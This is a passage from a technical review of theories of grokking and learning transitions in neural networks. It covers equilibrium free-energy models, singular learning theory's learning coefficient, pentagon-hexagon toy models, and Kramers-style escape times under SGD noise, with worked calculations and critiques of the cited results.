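Up to a constant, $d\,\tilde S$ is the free energy of one neuron divided by the temperature. The first term is the cost of alignment, since weight decay makes large overlaps improbable. The second is the benefit, which grows with the error that the network still makes. Their relative weight depends on one combination of the settings,

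$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise strength, $d$ the input dimension, $N$ the number of hidden neurons, and $\sigma_a^2/N$ the variance an output weight has without data. Doubling the dataset or halving $\sigma^2$ quadruples $u$, while doubling the width halves it. For $\varepsilon=-0.3$, new minima appear alongside the old one at $u\approx 30.2$. With $n=3{,}000$, $d=150$, $N=700$ and $\sigma_a^2 = 8/N \approx 0.0114$, $u$ reaches this value when $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.18.

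The change is abrupt because, at the transition, a partial overlap is less probable than either no overlap or a large one. For these settings and $\sigma_w^2=0.5$, solving the equations in the limit of large $d$ gives $b\approx0.295$ at the transition, so the network has learned about 70% of the linear part, while $c$ is still $-0.3$. An overlap of 0.7 then has a penalty of 0.49 and an equal gain, which makes it as probable as no overlap. An overlap of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.160 and a gain of only 0.150, because the cubic part contributes little until the overlap is large. The new minima therefore appear well away from zero, near $\pm0.7$ by this calculation and "roughly" at $\pm1$ in the description by Rubin and colleagues.

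### The mixed phase

Below the critical $u$, the only relevant minimum is at $\Phi=0$. The neurons fluctuate around it with a Gaussian distribution, somewhat wider along $w^*$ than in other directions, and none specialises. At the critical value, the minima on either side become as deep as the one at $\Phi=0$.

As $u$ increases further, only enough neurons move to the new minima to keep all the minima equally deep, because each neuron that aligns with $w^*$ reduces the network's error and so lowers the benefit of alignment for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour compressed in a closed container: droplets form because the pressure is high, and their formation relieves the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist over a range of volumes. In the network's mixed phase, some neurons encode the rule and others ignore it. With still more data or less noise, the network enters a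 third phase, in which the minimum at zero has lost its share of the probability and all the neurons specialise.

In the mixed phase, the overlap of a single neuron changes by a large amount, which makes the transition first-order, but the fraction of neurons that have changed grows from zero. The network's average output therefore has a kink at the transition, not a jump. An experimenter looking for a discontinuity in the equilibrium test error could miss the transition, even though a histogram of the weights shows it clearly.

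The second model, addition modulo a prime $P$, goes through the same three phases. Its neurons square their inputs, and the symmetries of addition split their weights into separate waves, one pair for each frequency. The penalty on a pair grows with the squares of its two amplitudes and the benefit with the product of those squares, so a wave with a small amplitude brings almost no benefit. At large amplitudes the benefit would outgrow the penalty without limit, so Rubin and colleagues add an unusual sixth-power penalty. They report similar results with a more natural one.

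For $P=401$ and 1,000 neurons, the equations predict that the mixed phase starts at $\sigma^2\approx0.227$ and ends at about 0.175. Over that range the remaining error falls by 30%. Neurons in the new minima have cosine-shaped weights, the same kind of solution that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. Rubin and colleagues did not train networks to check these numbers, though they note that the weights agree with earlier published experiments.

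### What the experiment measured

They tested the cubic teacher at four scales, training 200 networks at each scale, spread over 50 random datasets, for 360,000 epochs. The smallest networks had about 90 neurons, 53 inputs and 375 examples, and the largest had 1,400 neurons, 212 inputs and 6,000 examples. Each neuron provides one measurement of the overlap, so 200 networks with 700 neurons each yield 140,000 values, enough to compare even improbable overlaps with the theory.

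The measured distributions matched the predicted ones well, and in larger networks the match extended to rarer overlaps. On the low-noise side of the transition, the distribution had the predicted extra minima. The cubic part of the output was small at high noise and began to approach the teacher's value around $\sigma^2=0.18$ as the noise decreased. This bend was sharper in larger networks. Theory and measurement disagreed most near the transition, where the theory predicts the largest deviations for finite networks.

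This is good evidence for the equilibrium theory in the system it describes, because the theory predicted the shape of a whole distribution as well as where it changes. The experiment used noise levels of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the data show only that the change falls between 0.15 and 0.2, which is less precise than the figure of 0.18 suggests. The input dimension varied only by a factor of four. Bi and colleagues later applied a test based on system size to grokking itself.

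### The missing gap between training and test

The second approximation replaces the training set with an average over all inputs, so training error and test error become the same quantity. This removes the gap between them that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation "washes out" the generalisation effects. The modular model has no gap either, because it is trained on the whole addition table, which leaves no examples for testing.

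As a result, the theory contains no memorising state. Before the transition, the network misses the cubic part on both the training data and new examples. The competing minima belong to single neurons, which are either aligned with the teacher or not. This point is sometimes lost in later descriptions. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* presents the minima as memorisation and generalisation. It also credits Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but their experiments trained separate networks at each setting and did not take any network across the transition and back, as a test of hysteresis would require.

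An appendix to the paper uses simulations to connect the transition to delayed generalisation. Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, with a stronger cubic part ($\varepsilon=-1.2$), for 7 million epochs. As they reduced the width from 2,800 neurons to 1,400 and then 700, the extra minima appeared and deepened. At 700 neurons, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply, as in an ordinary grokking run. The narrower networks also kept getting better at the cubic part on test data after their progress on the training data had slowed.

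The same change in width that creates the new minima also produces a grokking curve, which supports using the equilibrium theory to predict which networks will eventually generalise. The theory doesn't predict how long the flat stretch lasts, which comes from the simulation alone. Rubin and colleagues present first-order transitions as a potential mechanism of grokking, and the link remains a conjecture.

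### What a delay requires

An equilibrium theory alone cannot predict how many steps a transition takes, because many training rules share the same equilibrium. In Langevin dynamics with small steps, for example, halving the learning rate leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged but doubles the number of steps needed to reach it. A theory of the delay also needs a reason for the network to stay in the poorer state after it stops being favoured, and a rate at which the network leaves.

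The binary perceptron, an older model, has a first-order transition. It is a single neuron whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, here learning from the outputs of another such neuron. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes its sudden change from poor to perfect generalisation as the dataset grows, with metastable states and hysteresis. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) puts the equilibrium transition at 1.245 examples per weight and reports that the poor state survives as a metastable state until 1.492. At 1.3 examples per weight, perfect generalisation is the equilibrium state, but a learner that starts in the poor state can remain there for a long time. At 1.6, no barrier keeps it there. With a training method that adjusts probabilities for the weights instead of flipping the weights themselves, the metastable range disappears and the change becomes continuous,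 at about 1.7 examples per weight.

For the second ingredient, the usual estimate is

$$\tau \approx \tau_0\, e^{\,d\,\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the height of the barrier in $\tilde S$ and $\tau_0$ is a time that depends on the training rule. The equilibrium theory can supply $\Delta$ if the overlap is the slowest quantity in the network. In the example above, the barrier is the shortfall at an overlap of 0.4, which is about 0.010. At $d=150$ the exponential is only about 5, so a neuron could cross easily. At $d=10{,}000$ it is about $10^{43}$, and the neuron would never cross in practice. The factor $d$ that sharpens the transition also lengthens the wait. This helps to explain how the experimental networks could equilibrate, but it also means that a long delay in a network of that size, close to this transition, would probably need another cause. Zhang and colleagues go further and report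 no entropy barrier at all in the networks they studied.

Exponentially long waits do occur in related models. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network that learns from a teacher network of the same design, with the number of examples $n$ proportional to $d^2$. Past a threshold in $n/d^2$, the equilibrium state changes discontinuously to one in which the learner's neurons align with the teacher's. With binary weights, the paper's sampling algorithm got stuck in a poorer, glass-like state. With Gaussian weights, both Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling a Gibbs distribution, could find the better state, but the time they took grew exponentially with $d$.

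*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) repeats the sampling test far beyond the threshold, at $n/d^2=1$. The threshold was 0.26 when the teacher's output weights were all equal and 0.30 when they had random signs. In both cases exponential growth still fitted the waiting times better, so a large surplus of data doesn't guarantee a short wait. With Gaussian output weights, the threshold was only 0.02 and the results were inconclusive. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), samplers for deep networks on CIFAR-10 images also spent a long time on a temporary plateau before they reached the stable equilibrium.

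### Theories that include time

The group behind the original theory has defended the equilibrium assumption and begun to extend it. In *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) note that equilibrium predictions have matched networks trained for a reasonable number of epochs with full batches and low learning rates. They also report that the loss relaxes about as quickly as other large-scale quantities, but concede that entropy barriers, or slow diffusion among solutions with almost no loss, could delay equilibrium. In their chapter on dynamics, they give grokking as a reason to study how training unfolds over time. Their equations there follow the output from early training to equilibrium, but only for an infinitely wide network with fixed features, where the specialised neurons of the mixed phase do not arise.

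Another paper from the group extends the theory to more architectures but stays at equilibrium. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how much data a network needs from the probability $p_0$ that a network with random weights would already match the target:

$$n \gtrsim \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}\,\ln\frac{1}{p_0},$$

where $k$ is the mean squared error of such random networks on the training set. The less likely a match is by chance, the more data it takes to make it typical. They apply the method to three-layer networks and attention heads, and it yields a number of examples, with no corresponding number of steps.

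Other researchers have added time dependence. Ersoy and Wiesner combine first-order transitions with an escape rate. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, derive an exact distribution of grokking times. Rubin and colleagues count an earlier version of that work among theories with a single trainable layer, which allow little feature learning. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, includes feature learning. The output layer first overfits to random features, and then each hidden neuron climbs an energy function whose peaks are the useful features. Gradient dynamics alone produce these features, so the network does not need to reach equilibrium to learn them.

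*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) predicts how much data a network needs to learn features and how long that learning takes. One example is phase retrieval, a task in which the network must find a hidden direction from data that do not reveal the sign of each input's projection onto it. For the network tested, with input dimension $d=5{,}000$, the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per input dimension. At 5 examples per dimension, the network never found the direction. At 10 it grokked after a training time of about 300, at 15 after about 100, and at 50 it learned quickly with almost no gap between training and test. The delay is longest just above the threshold, as one might expect near a phase transition. But it grows only with the logarithm of $d$, because the network is leaving a saddle, a point from which at least one direction leads downhill, and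 has no barrier to cross.

Measurements of grokking runs also show a long delay between the featureless state becoming unstable and the network leaving it. *Feature Lottery?* calculates when this state becomes a saddle during training. In 15 runs covering five configurations, this happened within the first 34 to 60 steps. The networks then took thousands of steps to leave, and the time varied by more than a factor of ten with the strength of weight decay.

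## Bayesian free energy and the choice between solutions

Rubin and colleagues could compute a free energy because their networks reduce to a single overlap, but most networks do not. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematical statistician Sumio Watanabe, approximates the free energy of a solution from its loss and a measure of its complexity. The control parameter is the number of training examples $n$, and the theory predicts which solution has most of the Bayesian posterior probability at each $n$.

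### The free-energy formula

Let $L$ be the average negative log likelihood, which is low when the network gives the training data a high probability. The posterior is then a Gibbs distribution at temperature $T = 1/n$, with a prior $\varphi(w)$ in the place of weight decay. Dividing the free energy of a region $R$ by the temperature gives

$$F_n(R) = -\ln\int_R e^{-nL(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL(w^*) + \lambda \ln n + c,$$

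where $w^*$ is the best solution in the region and $c$ collects the terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$.

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around $w^*$ shrinks as the allowed loss falls. If the loss may exceed its minimum by at most $\epsilon$, that volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$ for small $\epsilon$, apart from possible logarithmic factors. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the allowed range runs from $-\sqrt\epsilon$ to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A minimum where the loss is quadratic in each of $d$ weights therefore has $\lambda = d/2$, and $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of weights. The flatter loss $w^4$ gives $\lambda = 1/4$, and a weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In a neural network, many changes to the weights leave the output unchanged, so $\lambda$ is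 usually below $d/2$. Statisticians call such models singular.

The $\lambda \ln n$ term in the free energy formula comes from the volume of weights whose loss is within about $1/n$ of its minimum. The factor $e^{-nL}$ is close to its maximum only for these weights. Their volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, so its negative logarithm contributes $\lambda \ln n$.

Per training example, the score is $L + \lambda(\ln n)/n$. The factor $(\ln n)/n$ is 0.046 at $n=100$ and 0.007 at $n=1{,}000$, so complexity matters less as data accumulate. Suppose one solution is simpler and another has lower loss. With $c$ left out, their free energies cross where

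$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{|\Delta L|}.$$

As $n$ increases past that value, most of the posterior probability moves from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies such a switch between two regions as a first-order transition.

### Pentagons and hexagons

The toy model of Chen and colleagues, which compresses six features into two dimensions, is small enough to check these predictions by hand. Each input has one active feature, with a strength between 0 and 1, and the network tries to reconstruct all six. Its 18 weights are the coordinates of six arrows in the plane, one for each feature, and six biases. In the hexagon solution, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. Rotating the figure doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions that change it, so $\lambda = 8.5$. In the pentagon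 solution, the network ignores one feature. That feature's arrow and bias can vary within limits without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives $\lambda = 7$. The losses are 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon.

Without the constants, the crossing satisfies $n/\ln n = 1.5/0.02055 \approx 73$, which gives about $n = 445$. Chen and colleagues estimate the constant $c$ from the prior, which penalises the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases. The resulting difference in $c$ of 2.75 moves the crossing to $n = 601$, at the lower end of the 600 to 700 range they found by sampling ten random datasets at each $n$.

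The agreement is less secure than it looks because it depends on losses twice as large as the stated likelihood implies. That likelihood is proportional to $e^{-\frac12\|x-f\|^2}$, where $f$ is the reconstruction, so the negative log likelihood is half the squared error. The tabulated losses are the full squared error, as the five-feature version of the model confirms. There, a square ignores one feature and reconstructs the other four perfectly, so its squared error is one fifth of the average of $x^2$ between 0 and 1, or $1/15 = 0.0667$, which is the tabulated value. If the losses are halved to match the likelihood, the predictions miss the observed range.

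| Loss in the formula | Crossing without a constant | Crossing with the prior's constant |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error, as tabulated | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error, as the likelihood implies | 1,010 | 1,317 |

The sampling program may also have used the full squared error, which amounts to assuming noise with half the variance. Alternatively, the constant may be wrong. With halved losses, a constant of about $-3.0$ would put the crossing at 650. The prior contributes $+2.75$, but this leaves out terms of similar size. For example, the Gaussian integral over the hexagon's three extra constrained directions contributes $-1.5\ln 2\pi \approx -2.76$, which almost cancels the prior's contribution.

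The crossing also depends on chance in the data. With the full squared error, the pentagon's total loss over 600 examples exceeds the hexagon's by 12 on average. A direct calculation from the two solutions gives this difference a standard deviation of about 4 between datasets, enough to move the crossing by more than 200 examples. The sampling is good evidence that the posterior changes from pentagons to hexagons as $n$ grows. The formula predicts the direction and rough scale of this change, but the match at 601 adds little further support. The change is also not very abrupt in so small a model. Even in the version that fits best, the odds shift from about six to one for the pentagon at $n=500$ to about six to one for the hexagon at $n=700$.

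### SGD in the same model

Chen and colleagues ran SGD mainly to see whether the same polygons would appear. They started each run near a high-loss square so that the network would be likely to pass through several solutions. Only a minority of 30 runs made any transition. In those that did, the loss stayed flat, fell quickly to another flat stretch, and sometimes fell again, with each flat stretch at the loss of a known polygon. Each time the loss fell, the estimated $\lambda$ rose. In one sequence the loss went from 0.104 for a square to 0.069 for a pentagon and then 0.062 for a modified pentagon, whose bias for the missing feature gives a constant guess of 1/12 instead of zero. In a further 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior at $n = 100$, the flat stretches again lay at the losses of known solutions. Deep linear networks similarly go from simple to complex solutions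 as they pass from saddle to saddle.

Based on this resemblance, Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that every transition between two solutions during training has an antecedent, a transition of the posterior between the same two solutions at some $n$. They find a plausible antecedent for all but two of the transitions they observed. For those two, the calculation was inconclusive because the crossing would lie at very small $n$.

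This is a fairly easy test to pass. When the loss falls, the formula without its constant has a crossing if and only if $\lambda$ rises. The hypothesis is therefore close to the claim that training makes a network more complex as it becomes more accurate. It also does not imply that every transition in the posterior occurs in SGD. The posterior's change from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest in the model, yet SGD never made that change.

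The modified pentagon shows that the $n$ in the hypothesis need not be the number of training examples. It has the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon, 8.5, and by the formula its free energy crosses that of the ordinary pentagon at about $n = 1{,}600$, or 3,500 with halved losses. At the 1,000 examples that SGD used, the ordinary pentagon should be at least 30 times as probable as the modified one, and the posterior samples at that $n$ also contained more ordinary pentagons. SGD nevertheless moved from the ordinary pentagon to the modified one, lowering the loss but entering a less probable region of the posterior.

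Temperature may explain this. The posterior at $n = 1{,}000$ has $T = 0.001$. For SGD with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20, the one-weight formula $T = \eta c/(2B)$ gives 0.000125 if the gradient variance $c$ is 1, which is the temperature of a posterior with 8,000 examples. At this lower temperature, the loss matters more and $\lambda$ matters less. The estimate is crude because $c$ varies between weights and falls with the loss, but it shows that SGD on a given dataset need not favour the same solutions as the posterior for that dataset.

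### Grokking moves the other way

In the toy model, training moves to solutions with lower loss but higher $\lambda$. A grokking network already fits its training data, so its training loss can fall only a little further. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes grokking as a move from a memorising solution with higher $\lambda$ to a generalising one with lower $\lambda$, at nearly equal loss and with the dataset fixed. Lower $\lambda$ should also mean better predictions, since the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data is approximately $\lambda/n$ when the model can represent the truth.

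Cullen and colleagues distinguish the question of which solution the posterior favours from the question of when training reaches it. They apply the free-energy formula only to the first question. To study the second, they measure $\lambda$ during training, and they explicitly decline to treat sample size as training time.

Their network adds numbers modulo a prime $P$ with one layer of $N$ hidden neurons, each of which squares its input. In the memorising phase, they assume that the first layer stays fixed at its random starting values and only the output weights learn. Each neuron has $P$ output weights, so

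$$\lambda_{\text{mem}} = \tfrac12 P\min(l, N),$$

where $l$ is the number of independent directions that the random features can span. For modular addition with $N$ larger than $2P-1$ but much smaller than $P^2$, this lies between $\tfrac12P(2P-1)$ and $\tfrac12PN$. In the later phase, both layers learn. Each neuron then has $2P$ input weights and $P$ output weights. Multiplying the input weights by a number and dividing the output weights by its square changes nothing, which removes one direction, so

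$$\lambda_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac12 N(3P-1)$$

if the neurons are all distinct and the network is not too wide.

These formulas do not by themselves show that grokking lowers $\lambda$. In the main experiment, where $P = 53$ and $N = 1{,}024$, they give a $\lambda$ of at most about 27,100 for the memorising solution and about 80,900 for the generalising one. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons, in which case that smaller number replaces $N$. For $\lambda$ to fall from the highest memorising value, this number would have to be below about 343, a third of the width. To guarantee a fall from the lowest, it would have to be below about 35.

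The larger figure also exceeds what the training data allow. The training set has about 1,124 examples with 53 outputs each, so a perfect fit imposes at most about 59,600 conditions on the weights, and $\lambda$ for the training loss cannot exceed half that number, or 29,800. The formula gives too large a value because it counts every change to the network's function, including changes that affect only inputs the task never uses. It also compares a memorising network whose first layer is frozen with a generalising network whose layers are both free, which favours the memorising network.

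The measurements support the predicted fall in $\lambda$ better than they support the formulas for its value. Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the addition table with 100 random seeds. The average estimate of $\lambda$, computed from training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined, while training accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until the end of the transition, but then increased while $\lambda$ continued to fall towards a plateau, so the two quantities measure different things. The final estimate of $\lambda$ also grew linearly with both $P$ and $N$, as the formula for the generalising solution predicts. However, linear growth does not determine the absolute value of $\lambda$, and it would also occur if a fixed fraction of the neurons were distinct.

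The absolute values are hard to pin down because $\lambda$ is defined by a limit that no experiment can reach. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe the usual estimator. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, a Langevin sampler explores the neighbourhood at a chosen temperature $T$, with an extra force that pulls it back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

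$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\langle L(w)\rangle - L(w^*)}{T},$$

where the brackets denote the average over the sampler's path. If low-loss weights are plentiful nearby, the average loss rises little and the estimate is small. In a one-weight quadratic valley the excess loss is $T/2$, which gives the correct value of 1/2.

The definition assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, but these experiments apply the estimator throughout training. In the toy model, the sampler sometimes moved from a high-loss polygon to a solution with lower loss, which made $\hat\lambda$ negative. Cullen and colleagues found that changing the sampler's settings could change the estimate by orders of magnitude for the same trained network. They kept the settings fixed and compared only the curves, so the peak and decline are more reliable than any single value.

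Even an exact $\lambda$ would not give the grokking delay. Calculating the delay with the Arrhenius law, the exponential law for barrier crossing, requires the free energy at the top of the barrier, but $\lambda$ describes only the solutions on either side. Cullen and colleagues use Mandt and colleagues' Langevin picture to explain why SGD should move towards lower $\lambda$, but concede that the connection between the posterior and SGD is incomplete. This connection is weakest after memorisation, when the minibatch noise that would drive the movement has mostly faded.

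### Can training time stand in for sample size?

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives the strongest version of this idea, hypothesizing that SGD's preference between solutions at step $t$ changes like the posterior's at some sample size $n$ that increases with $t$. Training for longer would then have a similar effect to adding data, even though the dataset is fixed.

The best evidence for this comes from a case in which generalisation disappears. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from up to 16 examples in the input. Each rule came from a fixed list of $M$ rules. A network can do this task by ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules outside the list, or by memorising the list, which is more accurate on the training distribution. For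 $M$ between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and later switched to memorisation.

The free-energy formula gives this order if memorisation has the lower loss and the higher $\lambda$. Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for the fully trained networks and found that its value for memorisation rose with $M$, passing the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary generalisation began to appear. With shorter lists, memorisation was both simpler and more accurate, and the networks went straight to it. The theory passes a harder test here than with the staircases in the toy model, because comparing the values of $\lambda$ predicts which lists should produce temporary generalisation.

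This explanation fails for long lists. At any finite $M$, memorisation has the lower loss, so the posterior must favour it once $n$ is large enough, but the networks with $M \geq 362$ never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open, but consider limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference.

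Grokking is harder for the hypothesis to explain. If the memorising and generalising solutions have equal loss and the generalising one has lower $\lambda$, the first two terms of the formula favour the generalising solution at every $n$ above 1. There is then no crossing, however training time maps onto $n$. The same is true if the generalising solution also has lower loss. If its loss is slightly higher, the posterior favours it at first and shifts to memorisation as $n$ grows. Carroll's networks followed this order, which is the reverse of grokking.

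Only the constant can produce the right order. If the generalising solution has the larger $c$, perhaps because its weights are less probable under the prior, the free energies cross at

$$n = e^{\Delta c/|\Delta\lambda|}.$$

Carroll and colleagues also point out that their trade-off cannot explain grokking without the lower-order terms. Theorists understand these terms least, and in the toy model they already moved the crossing by more than a hundred examples.

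A larger training set can also affect grokking by giving the network more to memorise. The $\lambda$ of the memorising solution can then grow with the dataset while the rule's $\lambda$ stays the same, so the posterior might favour the rule only above some dataset size, as in the equilibrium theory of Rubin and colleagues. But this is a comparison between training sets of different sizes, and $n$ stays fixed within a grokking run.

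$\lambda$ can also fall outside grokking. Hoogland and colleagues tracked a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. Its estimated $\lambda$ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the model was forming a circuit for continuing repeated patterns. In a second transformer, trained on linear regression, the estimate fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000 while many weights in the normalisation layers collapsed to zero. They observe that a network can lower its free energy by reducing $\lambda$ at constant loss, but regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem. The formula makes the lower $\lambda$ preferable from the beginning, so it does not explain why the decline starts when it does.

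## Noise-driven escape over a barrier

The escape view is an attempt to account for the waiting time before a transition, which the learning coefficient does not. Ersoy and Wiesner argue for it most directly, using a law from chemical kinetics that needs some changes before it applies to SGD.

### The Kramers–Arrhenius law

Take one weight in a valley of the loss, under Langevin dynamics at temperature $T$. Let $\Delta E$ be the height of the pass into the next valley, measured from the valley floor, $h_a$ the curvature at the floor, and $h_b$ the size of the negative curvature at the top. The mean waiting time is

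$$\tau \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_a h_b}}\; e^{\Delta E/T}.$$

Arrhenius justified the exponential factor, and Eyring and Kramers added the prefactor. The mean wait $\tau$ is in units of gradient-flow time, so it corresponds to $\tau/\eta$ training steps. With both curvatures equal to 1 and $\eta = 0.01$, the prefactor is about 630 steps. A barrier five times the temperature then gives a mean wait of about 93,000 steps. Doubling the barrier or halving the temperature raises this to about 14 million steps, roughly 150 times as long.

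Berglund (2011) explains in *Kramers' law* where the exponential comes from. In any fixed stretch of time, the weight has a small probability of climbing out, and this probability shrinks exponentially as $\Delta E/T$ grows. If it fails, it slides back to the floor and starts a new attempt, independent of the last. The average number of attempts is therefore one divided by the probability of success. This independence also makes waits vary a lot from run to run, which gives experimenters a separate way to test the idea.

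With many weights, the escape time also depends on the curvatures in directions other than the escape path. A pass that is broad in those directions shortens the escape time because more paths lead through it. This changes the prefactor but not the exponent.

The Arrhenius law is easiest to check when both the barrier and the temperature are known. In training, researchers have to estimate both. Farid tested the law on text generation, where a language model picks each word at random, at a temperature the user sets. Escapes from repetition loops followed the law in two families of open models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The barrier in these tests is the gap between the model's score for the repeated word and its score for the best alternative.

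Escape times can grow exponentially even without thermal noise. Berglund notes that the exponential form also holds for systems whose forces do not come from a potential, with the barrier height replaced by the minimum action over escape paths. For SGD, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the time to reach the best minima, and both grow exponentially with $1/\eta$. A straight line in a plot of the logarithm of the waiting time against $1/\eta$ therefore supports escape in general, but it cannot show that the weights follow a Gibbs distribution.

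### Escape under SGD noise

For one weight, the SGD temperature is $T = \eta c/(2B)$, where $c$ is the variance of the gradient between examples. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, take the noise near a minimum to be proportional to the curvature, with $c \approx h$, and found a close match in a small trained network. A sharp valley is then hotter than a flat one. For a loss barrier $\Delta L$, their mean escape time is

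$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{h_b}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{q}{h_a} + \frac{1-q}{h_b}\right)\right],$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path.

The curvature of the valley now appears in the exponent instead of the front factor. Suppose both curvatures are 2, $q$ is one half and the exponent is 10. Halving $h_a$ while keeping the barrier the same raises the exponent to 15 and makes the escape time about 150 times as long. Under Langevin noise, the same change would make it only 1.4 times as long. In experiments with small networks on four datasets, Xie and colleagues simulated 100 escapes at each setting. The logarithm of the escape time grew linearly with the batch size, with $1/\eta$ and with the flatness of the valley, as the formula predicts.

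This formula still leaves out the fading of the noise as the training loss falls, which matters most for a network that has memorised its data. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, include it. For squared error, they derive a noise covariance near a minimum that is proportional to the loss times the curvature. Measurements on two image classifiers agreed that the noise falls in proportion to the loss late in training. Changing the unit of time so that the noise has constant strength replaces the loss in the equations by its logarithm, and the escape time becomes

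$$\tau \propto \left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right)^{\frac{B}{\eta h_a} + 1 - \frac{n_h}{2}},$$

where $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the losses at the floor and at the pass, and $n_h$ is the number of directions with appreciable curvature.

The wait now depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the floor. If the exponent is 10, a climb from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the wait by about 1,000, while an equally high climb from 0.01 to 0.11 multiplies it by about 26 billion. The wait grows without limit as the loss at the floor approaches zero, so batch noise is unlikely to move a network out of a memorising solution, where the training loss is close to zero.

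Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. They measured how long the loss took to climb to various multiples of its settled value, and the times followed a power law. However, the networks only had to reach a chosen loss, not cross an identified barrier, and the value $n_h = 9$ was partly chosen to fit the data. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) offers similar support from a simpler simulation with two weights. Noise that grew with the loss could reproduce how often SGD escaped within 500 steps, while noise of constant strength could not.

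All three laws make $\ln\tau$ linear in $B/\eta$, apart from corrections that vary more slowly, so plotting one against the other does not show which law holds. But the slope means something different in each law. Under Langevin noise it is proportional to the barrier height. In Xie and colleagues' law it is the height divided by a curvature, and in Mori and colleagues' law it is the logarithm of a loss ratio divided by a curvature. To infer a barrier height from the slope, one has to know which law applies and how strong the noise is.

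### Barriers created by weight decay

An escape theory also needs a reason for the barrier to exist. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, find one in L2 regularisation. They study linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. If every layer has weights of typical size $b$, a network with $D$ hidden layers has a penalised loss of roughly

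$$c_0\, b^{2D+2} - c_1\, b^{D+1} + \gamma\, c_2\, b^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The second term is the gain from learning and the third is the penalty.

With one hidden layer, the gain and the penalty both scale as $b^2$, so their coefficients determine which is larger. As $\gamma$ falls below the threshold, the gain becomes larger and the weights grow continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. With two hidden layers, the gain scales as $b^3$ while the penalty still scales as $b^2$, so the penalty is always larger close to zero. The zero-weight state is then a local minimum at every positive $\gamma$, even when a much better state exists at larger weights, and the transition is first-order. In the simulations, the continuous transition occurred near $\gamma = 0.45$ and the abrupt one near $0.15$.

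Ziyin and Ueda also trained networks from the origin with injected Gaussian noise. With two hidden layers, the loss rose slowly and then dropped steeply, and they interpret the height of the peak as the height of the barrier. Part of that rise would occur without any escape, because noise pushes weights that start exactly at a minimum away from it, which raises the loss.

Ersoy and Wiesner apply the same idea to one feature at a time. In their task, a feature is a pattern in the input that predicts a pattern in the output. Let $a$ be its strength in the data and $s$ its strength in the network. In a three-layer network, $s$ is a product of three weights. Training tends to make them equal, so each is $s^{1/3}$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\cdot 3s^{2/3}$. The penalised loss of the feature is

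$$E(s) = \tfrac12 (s-a)^2 + \tfrac{3\gamma}{2}\, s^{2/3}.$$

Apart from $s=0$, its slope is zero where

$$\gamma = (a-s)\,s^{1/3}.$$

The right-hand side rises from zero, peaks at $s = a/4$ and falls back to zero at $s=a$. For any $\gamma$ below the peak there are two solutions. The smaller is the saddle, the top of the barrier, and the larger is the state in which the network has learned the feature. They merge and disappear at the critical value

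$$\gamma_c = \frac{3a}{4}\left(\frac a4\right)^{1/3}.$$

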